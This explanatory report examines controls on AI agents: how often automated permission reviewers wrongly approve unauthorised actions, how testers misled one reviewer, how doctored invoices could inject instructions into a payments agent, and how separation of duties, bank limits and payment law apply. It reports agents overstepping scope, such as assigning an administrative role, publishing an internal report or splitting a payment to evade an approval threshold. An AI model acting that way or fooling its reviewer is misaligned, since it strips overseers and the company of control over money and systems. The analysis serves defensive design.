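The first independent test of auto mode found much higher miss rates. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine jobs such as deleting old files and restarting services. Many of the requests didn't make clear exactly which items the user meant, and similar items that the agent shouldn't touch were nearby.

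The agent attempted 142 changes that the researchers considered unauthorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%). In 51 of those cases the agent edited a file in the project folder, and the reviewer doesn't check such edits. Reviewing them later in version control works for program code, but some of the files in the test controlled running jobs and stored data. The reviewer allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised changes that reached it (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 legitimate changes.

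Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be difficult, while Anthropic's sample came from ordinary work. Someone who gives clear instructions should see fewer misses.

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, on Codex, and on Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent with a similar reviewer. They then added to each request a sentence stating what the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

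| Agent | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Unauthorised approved, limits stated | Authorised blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20% to 26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, the reviewers for Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of authorised actions than of unauthorised ones. The samples are small, but they show no sign that these reviewers could tell the two apart.

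The main reason is that the limits weren't in the requests. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's words nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't stated that limit. This finding is hard to reconcile with Ji and colleagues' description of their answer key as a mechanical application of each request's limits.

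People have trouble with such judgements too. For *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether 106 changes to office records were authorised. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the changes got no clear majority. So a high miss rate can partly reflect an unclear request, which suggests that replacing the automated reviewer with another one, or with a person, might not help much.

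Stronger models didn't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues gave the recorded requests for Codex and Qwen Code to more capable reviewing models, which missed about as many unauthorised actions as the original reviewers. With a stronger Claude model, Claude Code missed far fewer, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code blocks any action that gets no verdict. It blocked many legitimate actions for the same reason.

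Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. In the original runs, 91 of 384 tasks ended with unauthorised changes. When the agents repeated all 384 with the extra sentence, none proposed an action that the answer key ruled out. But Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. A real user might forget one, and the researchers didn't test partial or mistaken limits.

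Once someone has written down a limit on an agent's actions, a technical restriction can often enforce it in place of a reviewer. For example, the agent might use a credential that can't delete anyone else's experiment files.

### A better check, not a change in access

An architectural fix changes what an agent is able to do, whereas an automated reviewer leaves the agent's access unchanged and checks how the agent tries to use it. If the accounts-payable agent's scripts can read the bank credential, they will still have access to it after a reviewer is added.

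The reviewer may also judge the same action differently each time. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's reviewer judge the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A sandbox that blocks a folder blocks it every time. Trębacz and colleagues write that they don't expect systems like Auto-review to provide "deterministic guarantees", and that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands.

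Whether the automated reviewer counts as a compensating control depends on which other controls are in place. In Codex the sandbox stays on, so the reviewer mainly replaces the person who would have answered the agent's requests to leave it. If too many routine actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises users to "fix the boundary first", for example by giving the agent access to another folder it regularly needs.

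Anthropic's documentation requires a container or virtual machine for running unattended with no checks, but treats a sandbox as an optional extra layer for auto mode. For a user without a sandbox, the automated reviewer therefore does a job that isolation would otherwise do. This makes it a compensating control, and a much better one than a busy person clicking "allow", but it is much less effective than a sandbox at keeping a script away from private files. A persistent attacker has a fair chance of eventually getting past a reviewer that misses even 7% of attacks.

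Unlike a sandbox, the reviewer can check whether an action matches what the user asked for. When a user at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing records, the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer detected the mismatch.

Even so, a narrower credential that didn't let the agent assign administrative roles could have prevented the same mistake. Anthropic describes two other incidents that the reviewer stopped, and tighter access would probably have worked there too. In one, the agent tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site, which a network allowlist could have blocked. In the other, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster. A credential limited to the user's own jobs would at least have reduced the damage.

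Simon Willison argues for removing dangerous access, and he wants more independent confirmation that auto mode resists prompt injection. The tests by Ji and Yang don't provide it. Ji and colleagues left injection out, and in Yang's injection tasks none of the agents attempted anything unauthorised, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. The strength of Willison's case is that removing access doesn't depend on how well a reviewer performs, because an agent can't send out data it never had.

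Restricting agents' access is difficult because they often need it for their work. An engineer may need to assign administrative roles on some days, and an accounts-payable agent that can't send email or prepare payments isn't much use. Willison's approach works best when a company can split the job so that the agent reading strangers' invoices doesn't have the bank credential.

Another option is to let the agent act but make its actions reversible. The researchers who collected the 290 reports built a filesystem called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. While the agent works, YoloFS prompts the user only about sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because a secret can't be unread. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage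 in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. This is an architectural fix, because it limits the permanent changes an agent can make. It covers only files, so it can't reverse a payment.

### What people still approve by hand

Some customers in Vorwerck's article use auto mode for most but not all of their work. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, checks each tool call himself when the agent is changing live systems. An engineering manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages to other people. The engineer at Nuro who leaves agents running overnight still reads the agents' reviews of colleagues' code before they go out.

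These are a few selected users, but their choices make sense. They still require approval for a small number of actions that affect other people or are hard to reverse, but no longer for routine commands.

For the accounts-payable agent, an automated reviewer could reasonably check emails to suppliers, and the scripts could run in a sandbox. The reviewer would be much less useful for the $48,000 payment, because it decides whether an action is authorised by looking at what the user asked for, and here the user is the clerk. If the clerk tells the agent to pay the invoice, the payment matches the request, even if the clerk has no authority to spend that much or has made up the supplier.

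## Separation of duties and dual authorisation as business controls

Long before they had software agents, companies split the work of spending money between at least two people, so that a clerk could not invent a supplier and pay it without help. This is also meant to catch honest mistakes, but it doesn't always, as two expensive accidents at Citigroup show.

### Splitting a transaction between people

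Separation of duties means dividing a process so that no one person can both start and complete a sensitive transaction. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* says this addresses the abuse of privileges people legitimately hold and reduces the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". An organisation must document which duties it wants to separate and set people's access to match. Because a violation can span several systems, NIST advises considering all systems together.

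That advice matters for agents. Suppose one clerk enters invoices, a colleague maintains the supplier records, and the finance manager releases payments. The company then gives the clerk an agent with access to the mailbox, the supplier records and the bank. The clerk can do all three jobs through the agent, although nobody has broken a rule in any one system.

Dual authorisation is a stricter rule for a single action. NIST defines it as requiring "the approval of two authorized individuals" before the action takes effect. NIST presents it as a protection against insiders and suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder. It also advises organisations to consider the danger of delay when an immediate response is needed to protect the public, which is rarely a concern when paying an invoice.

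Many companies have one person prepare a transaction and another review and release it. Banks often call these two people the maker and the checker. When a clerk with authority to propose payments submits one, that can count as the first approval. If an AI agent prepares the payment instead and the finance manager releases it, only one authorised individual has approved it. To meet NIST's definition of dual authorisation, which requires two, a clerk would have to review the agent's draft and submit it under their own name.

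Computer scientists have a broader principle called separation of privilege. Roger Needham pointed out its relevance to computers in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes and the controls on nuclear weapons work this way. Two separate programs can hold the keys instead of two people, so a pair of agents could satisfy separation of privilege without providing dual authorisation.

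### What a perfect sandbox would leave undecided

In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper on what businesses need from computer security. They argued that earlier work had concentrated on confidentiality, which mattered most to the military, at the expense of integrity. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting that October, describes their proposed policy, which rests on well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail.

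A well-formed transaction changes data only in ways that keep the records consistent. For example, paying a supplier should reduce the bank balance and the company's debt to that supplier by the same amount. Software enforces this rule well, and the boundaries around an agent serve a similar purpose.

Separation of duties is meant to keep records consistent with what happens outside the computer. A ledger can balance and still include a delivery that never arrived. In a well-organised purchasing process, one person orders the goods, another records their delivery, a third enters the invoice, and a manager releases the payment. Each of them knows something the others don't, so a dishonest clerk who wants the company to pay for goods that don't exist needs the person who records deliveries to lie too.

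Suppose an accounts-payable agent has a perfect sandbox, never misreads an invoice and ignores every planted instruction. A clerk who is stealing from the company records a false delivery and tells the agent to pay $48,000 for it. The agent sends the right amount to the account on file. No improvement to the sandbox or the model would have prevented the theft, because the agent did its job correctly. An honest clerk could cause a similar problem by asking the agent to renew a contract that the finance manager had decided to drop, if the manager hadn't yet told anyone.

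A second person has to be involved somewhere in the process, but not necessarily at the moment of payment. A company could set its payment software in advance to pay any invoice under $5,000 that matches an approved order and a delivery record, without anyone looking at the payment. That is a sensible way to delegate spending, but somebody with authority still has to approve the rule and the orders, and the person who can add a supplier still shouldn't be the one who records deliveries.

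### How a business approval differs from a permission prompt

The approvals for the clerk's script request and the finance manager's payment release should differ in almost every way, even if they look alike on the screen.

| | The clerk allows a script | The finance manager releases a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The clerk gave the agent its task | The manager had no part in preparing the payment |
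| Authority | The clerk may use the computer | The manager may commit the company's money |
| Knowledge | A technical limit could usually settle the question better | The manager knows what the company has agreed to and still wants |
| Frequency | Perhaps forty times in a morning | A few times a day, if small matched invoices go through by rule |
| Enforcement | The clerk can often change the harness's settings | The bank holds the payment, and neither the clerk nor the agent can change that |
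| Scope | One command, which may start other programs | One amount, to one account, on one date |
| Accountability | Often nobody records who clicked | The manager's name is on the release, and the manager answers for it |

Some of these features do little without the others. An independent manager who knows nothing about the order can only check the arithmetic. Even a well-informed manager can't stop a payment that the agent sends by another route. And if the agent can change the account number after the release, the bank will send a payment the manager didn't approve. The bank should therefore tie the approval to the exact payment details and cancel the approval if any of them change.

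Accountability is harder to assess, because none of the experiments on agents' requests measured how much it improves people's decisions. Holding a manager responsible for something the screen didn't show is also unfair, and probably ineffective.

An approval doesn't have these features just because the approver holds a particular job title. For example, a finance manager who releases forty payments in ten minutes without opening any of the orders is only answering permission prompts.

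### When two approvals amount to one

The simplest way to defeat the arrangement is for the clerk who instructed the agent to approve the result. The clerk's approval has some value, because the clerk knows what the agent was supposed to do and may notice that it has done something else, but it provides no protection against the clerk. The bank's system may not detect the problem. If the agent has its own login, one user prepares the payment and a different user releases it, which satisfies the bank's two-user rule. The company should link each payment to the person who set the task and bar that person from releasing it. For an agent that runs on a schedule, the same restriction should apply to whoever wrote its instructions.

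A company might instead have one agent prepare payments and another check them. This is worth doing if the checking agent works from different information. For example, it could use a read-only login to look up the delivery record itself and never open the supplier's email. If both agents use the same model and read the same doctored invoice, they may well make the same mistake. Even a very good checking agent has no authority of its own to commit the company, and it can't be called to account afterwards. An administrator can also usually change both agents' instructions and could then complete a payment alone, which separation of duties exists to prevent.

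The finance manager could create the same problem by asking an agent to clear the approval queue. The bank would record the manager's name, but the manager wouldn't have decided on any particular payment.

Sometimes two people are involved, but both depend on the agent for their information. In Sotiropoulos's example, the finance operator approved a fraudulent payment after relying on a corrupted assistant's report. A third approver who read the same report would have helped very little. The approver's screen should take the amount and account number from the bank, and the order and delivery details from the company's own records. The agent's summary can appear beside them as an explanation.

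Thresholds create another way to avoid the manager's approval. Suppose the clerk may release payments of up to $10,000 and the manager must release anything larger. The clerk could pay a $48,000 invoice in five payments of $9,600, and the manager would never see them. A dishonest clerk might split the invoice deliberately, but an agent could do it just to finish the task after a refusal, with no intention of deceiving anyone.

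As with the daily cap, the remedy is a running total, kept for each invoice, order or supplier. The manager will then also have to review some legitimate instalments, which takes a little time. A clerk who invents several suppliers could still stay below the limit on each one, so the company also needs someone else to control additions to the supplier list.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates Britain's financial markets, one of the tools for building such an order wasn't working that morning, so the trader typed it directly into the order system. The trader entered 58 million in the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value in dollars.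 Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader did check the size of the order, but in a field that relied on a price feed that was down. The system had filled in a price of minus one, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure with a minus sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

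The system then displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, with only the first 18 visible. Some were hard blocks, which the operator cannot override, and others were soft blocks, which the operator can. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, puts the number of hard blocks at 65. The trader could cancel the whole order or override all the soft blocks with one click, and overrode them without scrolling down. One soft block concerned the total value of the order, but it didn't give the figure because of the missing market data.

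The hard blocks cancelled 58 of the 349 individual orders because each of those 58 exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. A final confirmation window showed the total value of the other 291, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm them.

| Stage | What happened | Value still going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Order entered | The trader put the figure in the wrong box | $444 billion |
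| Hard blocks | The system cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Soft blocks | The trader overrode all of them | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation | The trader clicked "OK" | $196 billion |
| Entry to the trading system | The system rejected 7 orders because of missing data and closed markets | $189 billion |
| Controls during trading | The system suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion | $24.6 billion |
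| Cancellation | The trader noticed the error and cancelled everything | $1.4 billion already sold |

The trading algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the day, which is the main reason so little of it went through. Even so, an index of European shares fell by about 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The firm lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

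People had several chances to stop the order after it left the trader's screen. The team that normally watched such trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were busy phoning colleagues to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The trader, who had clicked through 711 warnings eleven minutes earlier, found the mistake by looking at another system, which measured the firm's overall exposure. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion in one direction, but it showed $800 million in the other direction and rising quickly. The exposure figure was independent of the faulty order screen, and the trader knew what figure to expect.

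### Limits that were missing or too easy to change

A soft block leaves approval to the person who has just made the mistake. That person usually still believes the order is right, so the warning looks like a technical nuisance. In London, this was often a fair assumption. After a smaller accident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader told the firm that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. That summer, the firm's auditors had found that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

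*The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the design may have trained traders to dismiss warnings, since one click could remove hundreds of them. This is plausible, though neither regulator tested it. Requiring traders to scroll through all 711 warnings would have slowed them down, but might only have taught them to scroll quickly. A single line giving the total value of the order would have been much more useful.

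The more important failure was the lack of a hard block on the whole order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the accident. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order before any of it reached the market. A limit based on the number of shares that normally change hands in a day would also have cancelled it. London applied that limit to orders sent straight to exchanges, but not to those that went through the trading algorithm. The firm added both missing limits within two weeks.

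A hard block is effectively a soft one if the operator can raise its limit, because they can override it by changing the limit first. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders using a separate Citigroup system for quoting prices changed its maximum order value about 985 times without the required approval. Only 31 of the changes were increases, and the traders didn't know they needed permission. Linklaters advises firms to set up their systems so that traders can't relax a limit without authorisation from the staff who oversee risk.

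Limits can also become ineffective because nobody restores them. The firm had a control that suspended trading in a share after a sharp price movement. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, the firm raised the control's threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new setting for more than two years. On the day of the accident, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

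Dual authorisation is well suited to changes in the $50,000 cap on the accounts-payable agent's payments. The finance manager and a colleague could both approve each change and set a date on which the old cap returns. Such requests would be rare and easy to understand, and one careful decision would cover thousands of payments.

### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

No second person approved the London trader's actions at any step the regulators describe, so the accident shows little about how well dual authorisation works. An earlier accident at Citibank, another part of the same group, is a better test.

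Citibank handled payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing Revlon's money on to its lenders. On 11 August 2020, it had to pay the lenders some interest and move a few of them to a new loan. According to the United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), the easiest way to do this in Citibank's software, and perhaps the only way, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff would then direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal account so that it never left the bank.

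Citibank required three people to approve the transaction under its "six-eye" procedure. One entered the payment, a second checked the entry, and a senior manager in Delaware gave the final approval. But the software sent payments outside the bank by default. According to *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, an account of the case by the law firm Cadwalader, the staff hadn't properly overridden that default for the principal. Citibank sent the lenders the full principal as well as the interest, out of its own funds, and discovered this the next day.

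Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case, found that all three people mistakenly believed that changing one field would keep the principal inside the bank, when the software's manual called for changing three. The extra approvals therefore didn't help. The checker and the senior manager could have caught a typing error or a wrong account number, but this entry looked exactly as they thought it should.

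If each of three reviewers independently missed one error in ten, all three would miss only one in a thousand. That calculation fails when they share a misunderstanding, because an error that one misses is very likely to get past the others. The same problem affects two agents that use the same model, or two managers who rely on the same summary.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Revlon was in serious financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of its face value, so full repayment was a windfall for the lenders. Judge Furman ruled in 2021 that they could keep it. The appeal court set that judgment aside in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and weren't yet entitled to repayment. The appeal decided who owned the money after the transfer, and the judges took their account of the facts almost word for word from Judge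 Furman, so their decision doesn't cast doubt on his findings about the approvals. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

### Putting limits and approvals together

A fairly simple limit could have stopped the Revlon payment. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money to cover the interest. If the software had blocked payments to lenders totalling more than the borrower had supplied, the principal would have stayed at Citibank, whatever the three people believed about the fields on the screen.

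A bank may occasionally want to pay out more than it has received, so someone would need the power to lift a block on such payments. Citibank's staff were checking whether the entries on a screen were correct. The person lifting the block would have to decide whether Citibank wanted to pay Revlon's lenders $894 million of its own money. That is a much better question, and a senior manager can answer it without knowing anything about the software.

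Likewise, few people would have approved the London order, a $444 billion sale, if the system had stopped it and sent a colleague one line giving its size and purpose. The hard block gets the person's attention at the right moment because it is rare and the work can't continue until someone deals with it.

Hard blocks can't entirely replace the second person, because they have to allow legitimate business. Citigroup's new $4 billion limit would allow an order of $580 million from a trader who meant to enter $58 million. Similarly, the bank's $50,000 cap would allow the agent to pay $48,000 on a supplier's invoice for $4,800. Software can catch that error by comparing the payment with the purchase order. If the purchase order is also wrong, the finance manager may be the only person left who knows that the company has never spent that much with this supplier.

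The manager is less likely to notice a wrong amount if the bank's screen combines the morning's payments into one total. A total of $610,000 for forty payments may look normal even though one of them is ten times too large. Grouping small, matched invoices is reasonable, but any payment that is large, unusual or to a new supplier should appear separately.

These two accidents don't show how often business approvals fail. An approval that works leaves no court judgment, so the public record consists mostly of failures. Both accidents were also mistakes in entering a transaction, which software can often prevent. Nobody at Citigroup considered whether the bank wanted to sell $444 billion of shares or repay Revlon's lenders three years early, because nobody realised that those instructions had been entered. The accidents are therefore strong evidence against relying on approvals to catch errors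 that a limit could stop, but much weaker evidence about how well a finance manager would deal with a genuine-looking $48,000 invoice for something the company had never agreed to buy.

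## What payment and accounting rules require when an agent prepares a transaction

No general rule in US or EU law requires a private company to have a second person release a $48,000 payment. Some public bodies do face such a rule, including the EU's institutions, which must keep the officer who authorises spending separate from the accounting officer who pays. For most companies, the law either lets managers choose how payments are approved or determines who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong.

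| Rule | What it covers | Must a person approve each transaction? |
|---|---|---|
| US law on internal accounting controls, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Companies with shares traded in the US | No, managers may authorise payments one by one or by a general rule |
| Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | Business bank transfers in the US | No, but a company that turns down a second approval may bear the loss from a fraud |
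| Strong customer authentication | Online payments in the EU | Usually one approval by the payer, with exemptions |
| Market access rule | Orders that US brokers send to exchanges | No, the broker's systems must block orders over set limits |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Only for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match |

### Authorisation in US accounting law

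The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404, a listed company's managers must assess each year whether its internal control over financial reporting works. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on that control. Under section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must each certify the company's annual and quarterly reports.

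Neither section mentions approving payments. The closest rule dates from 1977, when the Securities Exchange Act began requiring these companies to keep controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". The finance manager's release of the $48,000 payment is a specific authorisation. A standing instruction to pay any invoice under $5,000 that matches an order and a delivery record is a general one. The law accepts both, so software may send a payment as well as prepare it.

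The authority still has to come from management. If the accounts-payable agent renews a subscription because it seems useful, and no manager has approved that renewal or renewals of that kind, the payment has neither specific nor general authorisation. The Exchange Act also defines reasonable assurance as the level that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. A company that let an agent pay every bill it received would have trouble meeting that standard.

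These rules penalize the company and its officers, and they don't transfer the loss from a bad payment to anyone else. Managers who find a material weakness in the company's controls must disclose it and can't report the controls as effective. An officer who knowingly signs a false certification may face criminal charges. An agent can't sign the certification, and the officer who signs it is responsible for controls that the agent carries out.

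### What auditors usually ask for

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't require different people to prepare and approve a payment, but auditors commonly look for this separation and for evidence that the approver reviewed something before approving. Much of what finance staff know as a Sarbanes-Oxley requirement is likewise an auditor's expectation. Under the PCAOB's auditing standard, if a company has too few staff to divide the work, the auditor considers whether other controls achieve the same objective.

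Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor may rely on earlier tests of a fully automated control if the program hasn't changed, because a program, unlike a person, doesn't get tired or distracted. That reasoning applies to the bank's $50,000 cap on the agent's payments, but probably not to an AI model that checks invoices, because the model can judge the same invoice differently at different times. When researchers gave Claude Code's automated reviewer the same actions three times, its judgments varied.

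An auditor who found an agent preparing payments would have reason to ask who can change its instructions, whether that person can also release payments, and which records the finance manager saw. A company that can answer those questions may be in a better position than one that has two signatures on every payment but doesn't know what either person checked.

### How US law allocates the loss from a fraudulent transfer

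Bank transfers between US businesses come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with small differences. It starts from the position that the bank bears the loss if someone else sends a payment order in a customer's name. The loss moves to the customer in three situations:

1. The customer authorised the order or is bound by it under the law of agency, which covers people who act for others.
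2. The bank and customer agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank followed it in good faith along with the customer's written instructions.
3. The customer refused a commercially reasonable procedure that the bank offered, and agreed in writing to be bound by orders the bank accepted under a different one.

In the second situation, the order counts as the customer's own "whether or not authorized", in the words of the Arizona Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders*. Courts therefore often have to decide whether the procedure was commercially reasonable for this customer, rather than who sent the money. A procedure can be commercially reasonable without being the best available. A court looks at the customer's wishes, the size and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers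 use.

None of this requires dual control, as banks usually call dual authorisation. But a customer that declines it can bear the loss from a theft, as happened in the Eighth Circuit case *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014).

### The company that declined dual control

Choice Escrow was a Missouri company that held buyers' money until property sales closed. Its bank, BancorpSouth, offered four protections: passwords, software that recognised employees' computers, a daily limit on transfers, and dual control. Choice declined the daily limit and signed a waiver declining dual control, so either of two employees could send money alone.

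In November 2009, Choice heard about a scam in which thieves stole companies' bank logins and wired their money overseas. The company asked BancorpSouth whether it could limit transfers to foreign banks. The bank replied that it couldn't block only foreign transfers and that "the solution is dual control". Choice declined again because one employee was often alone in the office.

A virus later infected a Choice employee's computer, stole her login details and let a thief imitate the computer. On 17 March 2010, the thief sent $440,000 to a bank in Cyprus. Choice couldn't recover the money and sued its own bank. The Eighth Circuit ruled that Choice had to bear the loss and revived the bank's claim for legal fees.

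The bank recommended human approval because it lacked the control Choice had asked for, which was in effect an allowlist of countries. That list would have stopped the payment without anyone reviewing it. A daily limit high enough for Choice's business could have let the theft through, because its ordinary transfers ranged up to a few hundred thousand dollars and it had sent a larger payment than the stolen one before.

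The judges thought dual control would have been an effective substitute. A thief would have needed a second employee's login details, and two people at one company were unlikely to fall for the same scam. Even an attempted theft would have left a pending payment that nobody at Choice recognised. The judges also weren't persuaded by the objection about an empty office, because one employee could have entered a payment in the morning and another could have approved it that afternoon. Choice could also have authorised more people.

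### Why the court didn't require human review

Choice also argued that a reasonable bank would have a person examine every payment order for irregularities, but the court rejected this. Article 4A lists algorithms, codes, encryption and callbacks as examples of security procedures and doesn't mention manual review. BancorpSouth had about 400,000 checking-account customers and said reviewing each transfer would be impracticable.

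A bank employee handled the stolen payment. Its memo line read "invoice:equipment", which was odd for a company that had little use for equipment. But everyone involved knew that the employee's job was to send the payment to the right place, so handling it did not count as human approval in any useful sense.

The court's support for dual control rests mainly on independent logins. It didn't find that a second person would judge payments well, because it didn't need to. The decision is good evidence that two credentials are harder to steal than one, but it offers little evidence about whether a finance manager will notice an invoice the company shouldn't pay.

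Customers sometimes win these cases. In 2012, another federal appeals court ruled in *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* that the bank's procedures were unreasonable, partly because its software had flagged the fraudulent payments as unusually risky and nobody at the bank had acted. In an earlier Michigan case, a bank lost after it allowed $5 million of overdrafts on an account that usually had a zero balance. Banks still have some incentive to automate. The Eighth Circuit reasoned that when a procedure leaves nothing to employees' discretion, a court has much less to examine in deciding whether the bank acted in good faith.

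### When the company's own agent sends the money

Choice lost its money to an outsider with stolen credentials. Suppose instead that the accounts-payable agent reads a doctored invoice and sends $48,000 to a thief, using a login that the company gave it.

The law of agency fits awkwardly here, because lawyers have traditionally treated software as a tool that can't be anyone's legal agent. On that view, the company has sent a payment with a faulty tool. Most states have a statute recognising contracts made by "electronic agents", but it doesn't cover Article 4A. This may rarely matter in practice, because an order that passed an agreed and reasonable procedure counts as the company's order whether or not anyone authorised it.

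Article 4A lets the customer shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order came neither from someone the customer had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got access through a source the customer controlled. A company whose own agent sent the payment using the company's login would find that very hard to prove.

Under Article 4A, software can also fill either role in dual control. BancorpSouth's system required a second authorised user with a separate login, and a bank's system may not detect that a user is a program. If the agent prepares payments with one login and the finance manager releases them with another, the company keeps the protection that the court valued. But if the agent has both logins, one planted instruction can make it prepare and release a payment. The bank would still have followed its procedure, so the company would probably bear the loss.

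Newer wording in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Authorized and verified payment orders* may make this clearer. It requires the bank to prove that it met its own obligations under the security procedure, and recognises that the procedure may also impose duties on the customer. If the customer must have an employee release each payment but gives that job to an AI agent, the bank shouldn't be responsible for the customer's failure.

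Companies can use the same law to give their payment limits legal force. If a bank ignores a customer's written instruction restricting payments, it can't use the second rule to shift the loss to the customer, provided the instruction was consistent with their agreement and the bank had a reasonable chance to act on it. An instruction such as "Accept no payment over $50,000 and none to accounts outside this list" could qualify. Choice's email about foreign transfers didn't qualify because it only asked whether the bank could block them. The accounts-payable company should put its limits in writing as instructions and get the bank to confirm them.

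### Approval tied to an amount and a payee in the EU

EU law comes closer to requiring human approval. Under the current Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a bank must normally apply strong customer authentication when someone pays online. The payer must supply at least two of three things: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

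For online payments, the EU technical standards in *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* also require the authentication to cover the particular transaction. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the code that approves the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code stops working, so an agent can't get a $48,000 payment approved and then redirect it to another account.

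According to Chambers' *EBA Q&A clarifies strong customer authentication requirements in open banking solutions*, a bank may reuse one element from the payer's earlier login, such as a PIN, but at payment it must ask for new proof of something the payer has or a new biometric check, such as a fingerprint.

This is a much better approval than a bare "allow" button because it shows who approved the payment and exactly what they approved. But it isn't dual authorisation, so a clerk who invents a supplier can pass the check with their own phone and fingerprint. A requirement for two signatures usually comes from the company's agreement with its bank.

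The rule also has exceptions that matter to a business:

- **Batches.** A payer can approve many payments at once with a code tied to the total and the list of payees. The finance manager could therefore lawfully release a whole morning's payments as one sum, despite the risk of missing a wrong amount.
- **Trusted payees and small amounts.** Banks may skip the check for payees on a list the customer has approved, and for online payments of up to €30, within cumulative limits.
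- **Corporate payment channels.** Banks may skip it for dedicated business systems that the national regulator considers equally secure. A large company's payment software may already send payments this way without anyone authenticating each one.

Under PSD2, a payer who didn't authorise a payment can generally get a refund. If the bank failed to require strong authentication, the payer doesn't usually bear the loss unless they acted fraudulently. The bank's record that someone used the right credentials doesn't necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment. But businesses and their banks can agree to drop several of these protections, so the accounts-payable company can't assume it has them.

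An agent that held a PIN and a device key could complete some of these checks by itself, but the checks would then show only that the agent was running. Giving the agent these credentials would also put the company in a weak position in a dispute, because PSD2 requires customers to take reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe.

### The successor regulation

A new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will replace much of PSD2. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* announced a political agreement on it in November 2025. Matt Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its formal position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. Parliament still had to vote on the text before it could become law. Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the regulation will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, so the current rules will stay in force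 until at least the middle of 2028.

The final compromise text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still links approval to the amount and payee. A payment is authorised only if the payer consents to it. It isn't authorised if a third party starts or changes it without the payer's consent, including by using stolen credentials. It is unclear whether a manipulated agent is a "third party", since the payer chose the agent and gave it access.

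The text also requires strong authentication when a customer raises their spending limits online. This would make it harder for an agent to raise its own cap through the bank's settings page.

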